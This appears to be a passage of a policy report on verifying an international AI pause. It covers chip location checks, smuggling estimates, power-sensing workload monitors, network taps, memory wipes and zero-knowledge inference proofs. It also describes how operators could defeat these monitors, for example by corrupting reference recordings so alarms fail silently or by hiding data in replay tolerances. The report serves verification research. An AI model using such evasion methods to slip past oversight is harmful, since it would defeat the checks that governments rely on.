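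Physical counts can also go wrong if the owner has time to prepare. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee describes smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached them to other servers. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation in person, but Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips are on the day of the count.

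### Measuring distance by signal delay

Monitors can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China but not Malaysia.

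A cheater can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a single fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy, so repeating the check can clear many false alarms. If a chip at its declared location has a 1% chance of replying too slowly each time, one round of checks on a million such chips would raise 10,000 false alarms, but only about one chip would fail three rounds in a row. This calculation assumes that the delays are independent, but a faulty network connection could slow every chip in a building for days.

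A missing response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, in storage, or running in a hidden data center with no outside connection. Monitors could require owners to produce unresponsive chips for inspection, but a thief or a front company that had already disappeared would not comply.

The secret key is another weak point. Someone who extracted it could install it in a device in Malaysia, which would then answer in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of stored keys in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

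The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay-based checks could soon run on chips as ordinary software, and relatively cheaply. It recommends combining them with a central register. CSET later compared these checks with inventory software and with inspections in person, by video and by mail. Only delay-based checks and in-person inspections met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Other ways of locating a chip electronically, such as GPS, did not meet the security criterion.

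CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as in-person inspections in every one. CSET expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but says they have significant shortcomings that policymakers have neglected.

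CSET evaluated these checks as a way to enforce export controls, but a pause would require more precise locations. For export controls, monitors only need to know that a chip is outside China. Under a pause, China could legally own the chip, and monitors would need to know whether it was in a declared data center or a hidden one across the city. They could not distinguish the two using a server 500 km away. They would have to put a trusted server in or near each declared site, or count the chips there in person.

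### Smuggling as a test

Chip smuggling offers a rough test of how well governments can track chips when someone is trying to hide them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This agrees with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, which has a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because many of the chips were powerful new models, the median estimate of their computing capacity is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

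Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with the chip diversions that US prosecutors or journalists had alleged. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from a single indictment. Prosecutors in that case allege that employees of the American server manufacturer Supermicro helped send $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000.

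Epoch AI's second method multiplied the estimated number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use vendors. It assumed that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000. The final figure of 660,000 combines the two methods, with more weight on the first.

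The two results look consistent, but both depend on guesses. For the first method, the most important guess is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists discover. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly because estimated discovery rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are about 25% and 33%. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, a 10% discovery rate would imply a total of 2 million, and an 80% rate would imply 250,000. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are similar in size, but they are weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

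Large-scale chip smuggling almost certainly takes place. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips in an incomplete search of three Chinese online marketplaces. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, described smuggling routes through universities and Southeast Asia that were still active. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with the export rules.

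The assumed discovery rate of 25% is below the 32% that Gan's model requires to deter a secret breakout from a pause. The real gap is wider, because Gan counts only violations that monitors find in time for the other side to respond, while Epoch AI counts smuggling that came to light at any point, including old shipments that investigators uncovered after catching a repeat offender. Epoch AI notes that US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

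In other ways, the smugglers had an easier task than a government would have during a pause. The US agency that enforces export controls has very limited resources, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, and few chips had any location check. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only had to hide the chips' journey there. A government that secretly broke a pause would also have to hide the running chips for as long as the project lasted. But it could use its intelligence services to do this, and could take chips directly from factories on its own territory.

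### US law and Nvidia's tracking software

The main U.S. proposal to improve chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and delay-based signals as the options. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. By late November, negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill, whose final text they expected to release in December.

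The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing.

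*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) raises objections that would apply equally to a treaty. The committee's version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random, so an owner might have time to move chips before each visit. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to require any security mechanism. And because the bill covers only chips in foreign countries, it would not help China check what American companies were doing in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

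On November 30, 2026, Nvidia ordered its newer cloud customers outside the United States to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' condition and inventory. Nvidia combines these data with signal delays to estimate where the chips are.

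The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which would be only about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 even if they were all B200s. It may catch a careless reseller, but it runs on machines that the customer controls, so a government could have its own engineers alter the program or the data it sends.

### Satellites, heat and electricity

If chips disappear from the records, monitors have to look for where they are being used. The largest data centers are easy to spot. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* compares them to small cities that use the output of entire power plants. Satellite pictures show construction work, power lines and rows of cooling units on or beside the buildings. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity by counting the cooling units, and in many places they can check this estimate against building permits and applications for grid connections.

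Heat is also useful evidence, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, commissioned aerial photographs of a Memphis data center belonging to the AI company xAI. The company had applied for permits for 15 gas turbines. The photographs showed 35, and thermal images showed that 33 were hot. The group found large equipment that the permit applications left out, but it already knew which building to photograph.

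A search for a hidden site would start without an address, and the site might be much smaller. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A site with 1,000 of them needs about 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for a factory or a large office building. A site with 22,000 would need about 31 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes, but many industrial plants use more. A government could put the chips inside such a plant, power them through its existing grid connection and release the heat through its cooling towers. It could also divide them among ten buildings using about three megawatts each.

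Searching for sites of this size would raise many false alarms, because almost every building that fit the description would be legitimate. Satellite pictures alone would seldom show what was inside, so inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, like the one nuclear inspectors gained after Iraq's secret program came to light.

Success at finding known data centers reveals little about how well a search would find hidden ones, because the owners of known sites apply for permits, announce their plans to investors and build wherever power is cheap. Comparing two search methods would not solve this problem. If satellites and electricity records identified the same 50 sites, there might be only 50, or the owners of the others might have evaded both methods.

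A better test would have one team hide computing equipment, or something that used power and gave off heat in the same way, while another team searched for it. The test would need many trials, because even if the searchers found ten out of ten hidden sites, the true chance of missing a site could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even with many trials, the result would apply only to hiding places as good as those the first team chose.

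### Insiders and intelligence

People have exposed hidden nuclear programs that instruments missed. A defector told the US government about Iraq's uranium enrichment, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and staff interviews likely to be effective, partly because they have worked before. They can also expose many kinds of violation, from secret chip production to forbidden research.

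A hidden data center would need people to move the chips, connect the power and run the training. Suppose 200 people know its purpose and each has a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. If they act independently, the chance that at least one tells within a year is about 87%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. The value of whistleblowers therefore depends on how well a state can choose, watch and intimidate a small group of people. Monitors would have trouble estimating that from outside.

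Much of the evidence on smuggling came from people who were willing to talk. According to Allen, reporters from the news site The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in 2024, and each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Wall Street Journal reporters contacted 25 of more than 70 distributors. These sellers were willing to talk because they wanted customers and were not breaking Chinese law. Engineers at a secret military site would have neither of these reasons to speak to a journalist.

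Intelligence agencies can also track chip shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered likely to end up in China. A tracker can lead investigators to a building that satellite analysts would have missed. But agents can use this method only on shipments they already suspect, and it cannot find chips that never leave the country where they were made.

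### How much compute could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could hide under Plan A, the project's proposal for a joint slowdown. It is 80% confident that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China, also competently, starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. The United States might still suspect a hidden project without being able to prove it.

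The table applies these shares to the stock of 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and adds the smuggling estimate for comparison. It assumes H100 chips running at half their rated speed. The last column shows how long the chips would take to reach the MIRI draft's limit on training new models if all of them were used for one training run.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP per year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
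|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, low end (0.1%) | 22,000 | 31 MW | 3 × 10^26 | 1 day |
| Plan A, high end (1.4%) | 310,000 | 430 MW | 5 × 10^27 | 2 hours |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (3%) | 660,000 | 920 MW | 10^28 | 50 minutes |

Even the most optimistic row is a serious problem for a strict pause. With 22,000 chips, a hidden project could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 model in about four days, and better algorithms could let it do more each year with the same chips. Monitors who took months to find the site would arrive long after it had broken the limit.

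The same percentages will represent more chips as the world's stock grows. The Plan A scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 0.1% would be 200,000. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret Chinese project is 1.5 million, or about 0.75% of that stock, before allowing for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario assumes 500,000. Plan A accepts hidden projects on this scale because the declared projects would have more than a hundred times as much compute. For MIRI, the danger would grow with the number of hidden chips, even if monitors missed the same percentage each year.

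The smuggling record suggests that the low end of the range would be hard to achieve. Smugglers moved about 3% of the world's compute into China over two years, which is 30 times the share in the first row and about twice the share in the second. Astral Codex Ten reports that, according to the plan's team, monitors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5%, about 330,000 H100-equivalents, is close to the high end of the range.

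Most smuggled chips, however, may be in ordinary Chinese data centers, and China could declare them all on the first day of a pause. If it declared only some, monitors could not detect the shortfall from American sales records, which would still list the chips under the companies in Malaysia or Singapore that bought them. Monitors would have to trace each missing shipment or offer an amnesty that made declaring the chips more attractive than hiding them. The smuggling figure also leaves out chips made in China, which the government could divert before they entered any register.

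## Telling training from permitted use: experiments in declared data centers

Once inspectors know where a data center is and how many chips it has, they still need to find out what the chips are computing. During a pause that allows inference, the operator could legally run all of them at full power around the clock. Researchers have proposed several ways to check that none of this work is training:

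| Method | What it would do | Furthest test by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensing | Recognize training from the electric current a chip draws | One H200 chip |
| Network taps with recomputation | Fingerprint the traffic and repeat a random sample of the work | Pilot under construction on one rack |
| Bandwidth limits | Keep racks from exchanging enough data to train a model together | Calculations |
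| Memory wipes | Erase newly trained weights before anyone can use them | One early trial |
| Cryptographic proofs | Prove that an approved model produced an answer | A 400-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip |

### Reading the electric current

A chip's current changes within milliseconds as its work changes. During training, the chip repeatedly processes a batch of examples, calculates how to reduce the model's errors and updates its weights. Inference has no update step, so the current follows a different pattern. A sensor clamped around the power cable can record these patterns without access to any data, and the operator's software cannot alter the reading.

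Researchers can use such recordings to train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while it ran 17 models in inference and in three kinds of training. They added 680 recordings of attempts to evade detection. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used measurements from the chips' built-in sensors and tested 20 families of evasion on nine chip models.

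Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the two classifiers reached 97% and 98% accuracy but did worse against some disguises they had not been trained on. Against the hardest of these, detection fell to 48–88% in the first study and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with a second test that checks for each weight update. Another weakness of Rahman and Tajdari's method is that the built-in sensors report through software the operator controls.

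The alternative is to record what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. This requires no examples of cheating. Kimpson tested it by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recording the current for 23.4 hours. All the AI runs used the same small model, with 168 million weights. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

A statistical model learned what five-second stretches of this work look like and scored new stretches by how unusual they were. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold so that 95% of their stretches scored below it. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive, overlapping stretches exceeded the threshold, so one unusual stretch could not trigger an alarm by itself.

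The method flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in a day of ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle.

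Even with no misses in 188 episodes, the true miss rate for such episodes could be as high as 1.6%, at 95% confidence. The method's performance in a real data center is less certain. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than the test model and run on many chips at once, and real customers' requests vary more than test runs do. Kimpson also did not test the method against an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise until the disguise works.

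### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on the reference recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If they leave out a kind of permitted work, the monitor flags that work as a violation. When Kimpson used a reference that contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because inspectors would see at once that something was wrong.

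Other mistakes cause silent failures. The system learns what is normal from one set of recordings and sets its alarm threshold with another. If the second set contains something the first lacked, the system scores it as very unusual and sets the threshold high enough to let it pass. Kimpson produced this failure by including idle time only in the second set, which could have been an honest mistake. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms, so to inspectors it would have looked like a working monitor watching an honest operator.

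An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running some training while the inspectors made their recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor no longer detected a hidden training run that shared the chip with inference. Enough training in the first set of recordings also disabled the monitor, because it learned to treat training as normal.

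Inspectors can look for silent failures by running some training themselves and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would expose the honest mistake, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training. The deliberately corrupted monitor would pass, because it still flagged over 99% of undisguised training even though it missed the disguised run. Inspectors would therefore have to test with disguised training too. They would also need full control of the chip while making the reference recording.

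### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for a single chip, but if every chip in a data center with 100,000 chips had that rate, monitors would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour. With other threshold settings, the same recordings gave up to four false alarms.

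Combining signals from several chips could cut this number, because a training run large enough to matter would use many chips at once. Suppose false alarms last ten seconds each and occur independently on different chips. If monitors responded only when at least two of the eight chips in a server had overlapping alarms, they would receive about 25 false alarms an hour from 100,000 chips. Requiring three would reduce this to about one every two days.

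These figures are probably too optimistic. Chips in the same server often work on the same job, so one unusual but legal job could set off all eight. Kimpson's data come from a single chip, so they can't show how often that would happen. A cheater who knew the rule could also train on just two chips in every server, for a total of 25,000 chips. To catch this, monitors could add up each chip's time in alarm over several days. At Kimpson's rate, a chip doing only permitted work would have two or three brief alarms a day, while a chip that was training would be in alarm for hours.

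### Checking the work with network taps

A current sensor can show that a chip is doing something unexpected, but not what it is doing. Network taps with recomputation would check the declared work itself. In the design from *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, this takes five steps:

1. The operator declares which models and programs the data center runs.

2. Taps on the cables calculate a fingerprint, called a hash, of the data that enters and leaves. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the data, but it doesn't reveal what the data say. The monitors receive only the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

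3. Later, the monitors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to an isolated facility.

4. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that the operator has not changed the data. They then run the declared model on the recorded inputs.

5. The computers compare the results with the recorded outputs and send the monitors only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "match" or "no match".

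The operator can't prepare for the check, because the hashes fix the record before anyone knows which parts the monitors will choose. If the operator had passed off training as inference, the declared model would not reproduce the recorded outputs.

Random sampling reduces the number of answers monitors have to repeat. If they repeat one answer in 1,000, an operator who falsified 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of getting caught at least once. If each answer is limited to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, 3,000 answers take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the MIRI draft's limit on new training runs.

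*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the cables between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. In principle these taps are enough, because the operator has to use those cables to send instructions to the chips and collect the results. This assumes there is no other way to move data in or out, so guards would have to make sure nobody left with a hard drive.

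Taps on the much faster connections inside the data center would add protection by recording what the chips send each other. Cankaya puts their cost at 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site. Because of the volume of traffic, he expects them to record only random samples. Suitable equipment already exists for optical fiber, and stock exchanges use similar devices. The short copper links within racks are harder to tap. Manufacturers would have to build access into their own components, and production could not start for at least a year.

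An operator could also hide messages in details that a replay doesn't check, such as the exact timing of the traffic or unused fields in the address information. Cankaya suggests a gateway at the edge of the data center that rewrites these details. The gateway has to be one that neither side can secretly control, and so far it is only a design.

### Why honest replays sometimes differ

A replay may fail to match even if the operator is honest. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On AI chips, the order can depend on the software version and on how many other requests the chip is handling. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, many large models send each token to only a few of their specialized parts, and this choice can also vary between runs.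 Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a change in one token changes every token after it.

Even rare mismatches would be a burden, because monitors might screen millions of workloads a day. If they replayed a million answers a day and 0.01% of the honest ones failed to match, they would have 100 false alarms to resolve daily.

Operators could avoid most mismatches by using software that always performs its calculations in the same order. DeepSeek reports that this slows its training only minimally, and the American company Thinking Machines reports a 5% slowdown. The slowdown could be larger at other companies, which have tuned their software for speed.

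Monitors could instead tolerate small differences, but an operator could then hide data in those differences. Suppose a data center produces 100 million tokens a second, or about 200 MB. If 1% of this could carry hidden data, the operator could smuggle out a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about six days. At 0.01%, it would take about 19 months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also sets a target below 0.01%, to stop developers from secretly sending out large numbers of AI answers for use in reinforcement learning.

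*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) limits the differences by checking each step separately, starting from the recorded result of the previous step, so that rounding errors cannot build up. In tests with five models, this method rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest computation. The false alarm rate on the hardware Song used is therefore below about one in 600,000 blocks, at 95% confidence.

Recomputation with taps had reached only the pilot stage by late 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that the engineering firm Amodo is building on a rack of H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a technique that repeats the computation with the same random choices and allows for small numerical differences. Amodo's description gives no detection or false alarm rates.

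The startup Lucid Computing has taken adversarial testing further. It operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is better evidence than a test by the equipment's designers, but a few racks can't reproduce the traffic of a data center with thousands.

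### Making declared data centers bad at training

Governments could also try to make training impractical in data centers that are supposed to run only inference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, and data centers have a separate high-speed network for this. Inference can probably run without that network if engineers rewrite some of the software. Operators could then remove the network and limit each rack's remaining connection to around 10 MB per second, since a rack that serves text probably sends and receives only a few MB per second.

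At that speed, sending a full update for a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per weight. Ordinary training exchanges an update at every step, and a step may take only ten seconds.

Low-communication training lets developers partly get around such limits. Each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares a compressed summary of what has changed. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way. Its copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compression made each update 146 times smaller than it would have been at four bytes per weight.

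With the same settings, an update for a trillion-weight model would be about 27 GB. Each rack would compute for 5 minutes, at ten seconds a step, and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update, so training would take about ten times as long as without the limit.

The evidence for this estimate is weak. Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model, and its developers trained 20 copies, whereas a frontier data center would need thousands. They also did not compare it with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much the method lowers the model's quality. Better compression would also reduce the slowdown. If updates were another ten times smaller, training would take only about twice as long as without the limit.

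A tenfold slowdown would not be enough for a strict pause, because a data center with 100,000 H100 chips would still reach the MIRI draft's limit on new models in a little over two days, instead of about six hours. A slowdown of more than about 1,000 times would add little, because hidden sites might hold a thousandth of the world's compute anyway. A limit of 10 MB per second would also disrupt services that generate video or monitor a user's screen, which need far more bandwidth.

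Memory wipes would make low-communication training harder. After each wipe, the operator could reload only approved weights, so a rack would lose any training progress it had not already sent elsewhere. With daily wipes and a limit of 10 MB per second on outgoing data, a rack could send out at most 864 GB between wipes, less than one full update for a trillion-weight model.

To check a wipe, monitors can send the rack enough random data to fill its entire memory and then ask for the data back. If the rack returns all of it, there was no room left for anything else. Amodo's first attempt to provably wipe a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 TB of storage unwiped. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes.

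A 43-minute wipe is still much too slow for the schedule in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which calls for a wipe every few minutes so that the operator doesn't have time to copy newly trained weights to other servers. A rack that worked for five minutes between wipes would spend about 90% of its time being wiped.

The same analysis guesses that wipes this frequent, or a sufficiently strict limit on covert data, would make training infeasible with current algorithms. It expects developers would need at least a year to find a way around either, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That exception matters because existing AI models would stay in use during a pause and could help find a workaround.

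### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Recomputation requires the operator to bring its weights and its customers' text to a facility where the other side has equipment. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights. For each answer, the operator can then produce a file proving that a model with those weights computed the answer from a given input. The proof turns the computation into a large set of equations and tests them at random points that the operator can't predict, so a false computation has a negligible chance of passing. Anyone can check the file without learning the weights.

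Researchers have long thought such proofs required too much computation for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which reduced the computation enough to handle Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

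FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Before the first proof, the operator has to spend about 39 minutes preparing a commitment, which lasts for roughly 16 million requests. Per chip, producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as ordinary inference, and about 94 times under the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

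Proving every answer with that much overhead is impractical, but monitors would need only a sample. If they demanded proofs for one answer in 10,000, chosen at random after the operator had sent the answers, the overhead would be less than 1%. An operator who falsified 30,000 answers would have a 95% chance of getting caught. Generating 30,000 answers at FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens and 17 billion active weights takes about 10^18 FLOP, or a millionth of the MIRI draft's limit.

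This calculation assumes that a proof exposes any false answer, but Solberg notes that by default FlashProve checks only the single token that follows the text it has processed. An optional setting checks every token of the answer, but less strictly. Most AI services choose tokens at random to make their answers less repetitive, and neither setting checks whether the operator followed the rules for doing so.

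FlashProve also proves the outputs of a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so FlashProve uses a version of the model converted to integer arithmetic. In tests on two sets of text, the converted model preferred a different next token from the 16-bit version at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An honest operator who served the ordinary model would therefore often be unable to prove the model's answers. Either the operator would have to serve the integer version to customers, or the monitors would have to accept approximate matches.

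Solberg's own system, Sable, handles up to 16,384 tokens and checks every token of an answer, including the random choices. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg measured this against Sable's own integer version of the model, so it is not directly comparable with FlashProve's figure. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses.

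Song's system lets companies keep their ordinary arithmetic and proves only a random sample of the steps behind each answer. Song has produced complete proofs only for much smaller models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU. Under the default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Song designed the system mainly to help customers detect a company secretly using a cheaper model, which usually changes much more than half of the computation. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

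Some AI chips can already sign a statement about which software they are running, a feature called confidential computing. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but both governments would have to trust the manufacturer and its secret keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions are usually unsuitable for the largest models, and that the feature gives limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. During a pause, the likely cheater would have that access because it would own the building, and it could spend months experimenting on identical chips.

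None of these proofs shows what the rest of the data center was doing. Song points out that a proof establishes that the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. An operator could therefore prove every answer correct and still train a model on spare chips. Monitors could compare the declared work with the data center's total capacity, but a small error could hide a lot of computation. If they accounted for 95% of the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, the remaining 5%, equivalent to 5,000 chips, could reach the MIRI draft's limit in less than five days. Current sensors could help account for the rest, because they measure each chip's activity whether or not the operator declares it.

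### Agreements that permit some training

These methods work best if an agreement bans all training in the data centers it covers. Plan A starts with such a ban, but the MIRI draft would allow approved training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. Companies may also want to fix safety problems in existing models, which can require training.

Kimpson's experiments show why it is a problem to let companies train models on the same chips that serve their customers. Inspectors would have to include the legal training in the reference recording, and the monitor could then miss forbidden training. Bandwidth limits and memory wipes would also obstruct legal training as much as illegal training. A treaty could avoid this by confining legal training to a few designated clusters and allowing only inference in the other data centers.

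In the designated clusters, monitors could check the training. The operator would save the state of the model at regular intervals, and monitors would rerun the training for randomly chosen intervals, using the saved state and the recorded data. Rerunning training requires much more data than repeating an answer. A million tokens of text take up about 2 MB, but the weights and other numbers needed to resume training a trillion-weight model take up 10 to 20 TB. A treaty could use this difference in inference-only data centers by limiting each computation to a few megabytes of new input. Operators could still answer long prompts but would have no legal way to load a half-trained model.

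Sampling is less effective for training records than for answers. To disguise a large training run as inference, an operator would have to falsify a huge number of answers, so monitors are likely to find some of them. A training record might need only one false interval, in which the operator replaced the declared model with a better one from a hidden site. If the record had 10,000 intervals and monitors repeated 100 of them, they would have a 1% chance of choosing the false one, though they might still notice that the model had suddenly improved. Cryptographic proofs would make such substitutions harder to hide, but *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

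Checks that a data center is running only inference don't show what the answers are used for. In reinforcement learning, producing the answers that a model learns from can take much of the computing. An operator could have an approved model generate them in a declared data center, where every replay would match and every proof would be valid, and then update the weights at a hidden site. The declared data center could not legally run the improved model, because its weights would not be on the approved list, but the hidden site could run it anyway. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* considers using approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to defend against. To detect it, monitors would have to examine what the model was working on.

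## Inspecting research with AI systems: proposals and evidence on reliability

Monitors would have to read a model's prompts and answers to find out what it was working on, because sensors and network taps can't reveal that an answer contained a design for a better training method. Monitors would have a similar task with human researchers, whose most valuable product may be an idea that fits into a few pages of code.

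### Why a pause may have to cover research

Because better algorithms save compute, a pause that limited only training runs would weaken as research continued. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on such research. Scher uses the MIRI draft agreement as the example but leaves open exactly what to ban. Candidates include work that would make frontier models more capable and work that would undermine the monitoring, such as new ways to train a model across scattered chips.

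Small experiments are hard to police. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. Developers created about half of these methods using fewer than eight H100-equivalents or, measured by total computation, about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100 chips running at half their rated speed could do that much computation in about three days. The MIRI draft would not require monitors to watch such a cluster, since it allows up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

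But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ones work at scale. That makes the later stages of research easier to detect.

The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have relevant skills, and guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 30,000 people do this work now, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 researchers. These figures will matter less once AI systems can do most of the research, because a hidden project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

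Research leaves records. Researchers save code, log experiments and discuss results because they would otherwise lose track of their work, and AI agents leave prompts and outputs. These records stay under the control of the people who made them, and research has no equivalent of the seismic waves from a nuclear test, which the tester cannot control.

### What monitors would examine

Scher lists 28 possible methods and groups them by what they target:

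| Target | What monitors would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, searches | A small team with a few chips may give little away |
| Declared companies | Code, experiment logs, research plans, employees' work devices | Researchers may keep some work off the record |
| Declared chips | Training code and data, prompts and answers | Hidden chips escape the check |
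| Spread of capable models and methods | Security and limits on publication | Prevention doesn't show that research has stopped |

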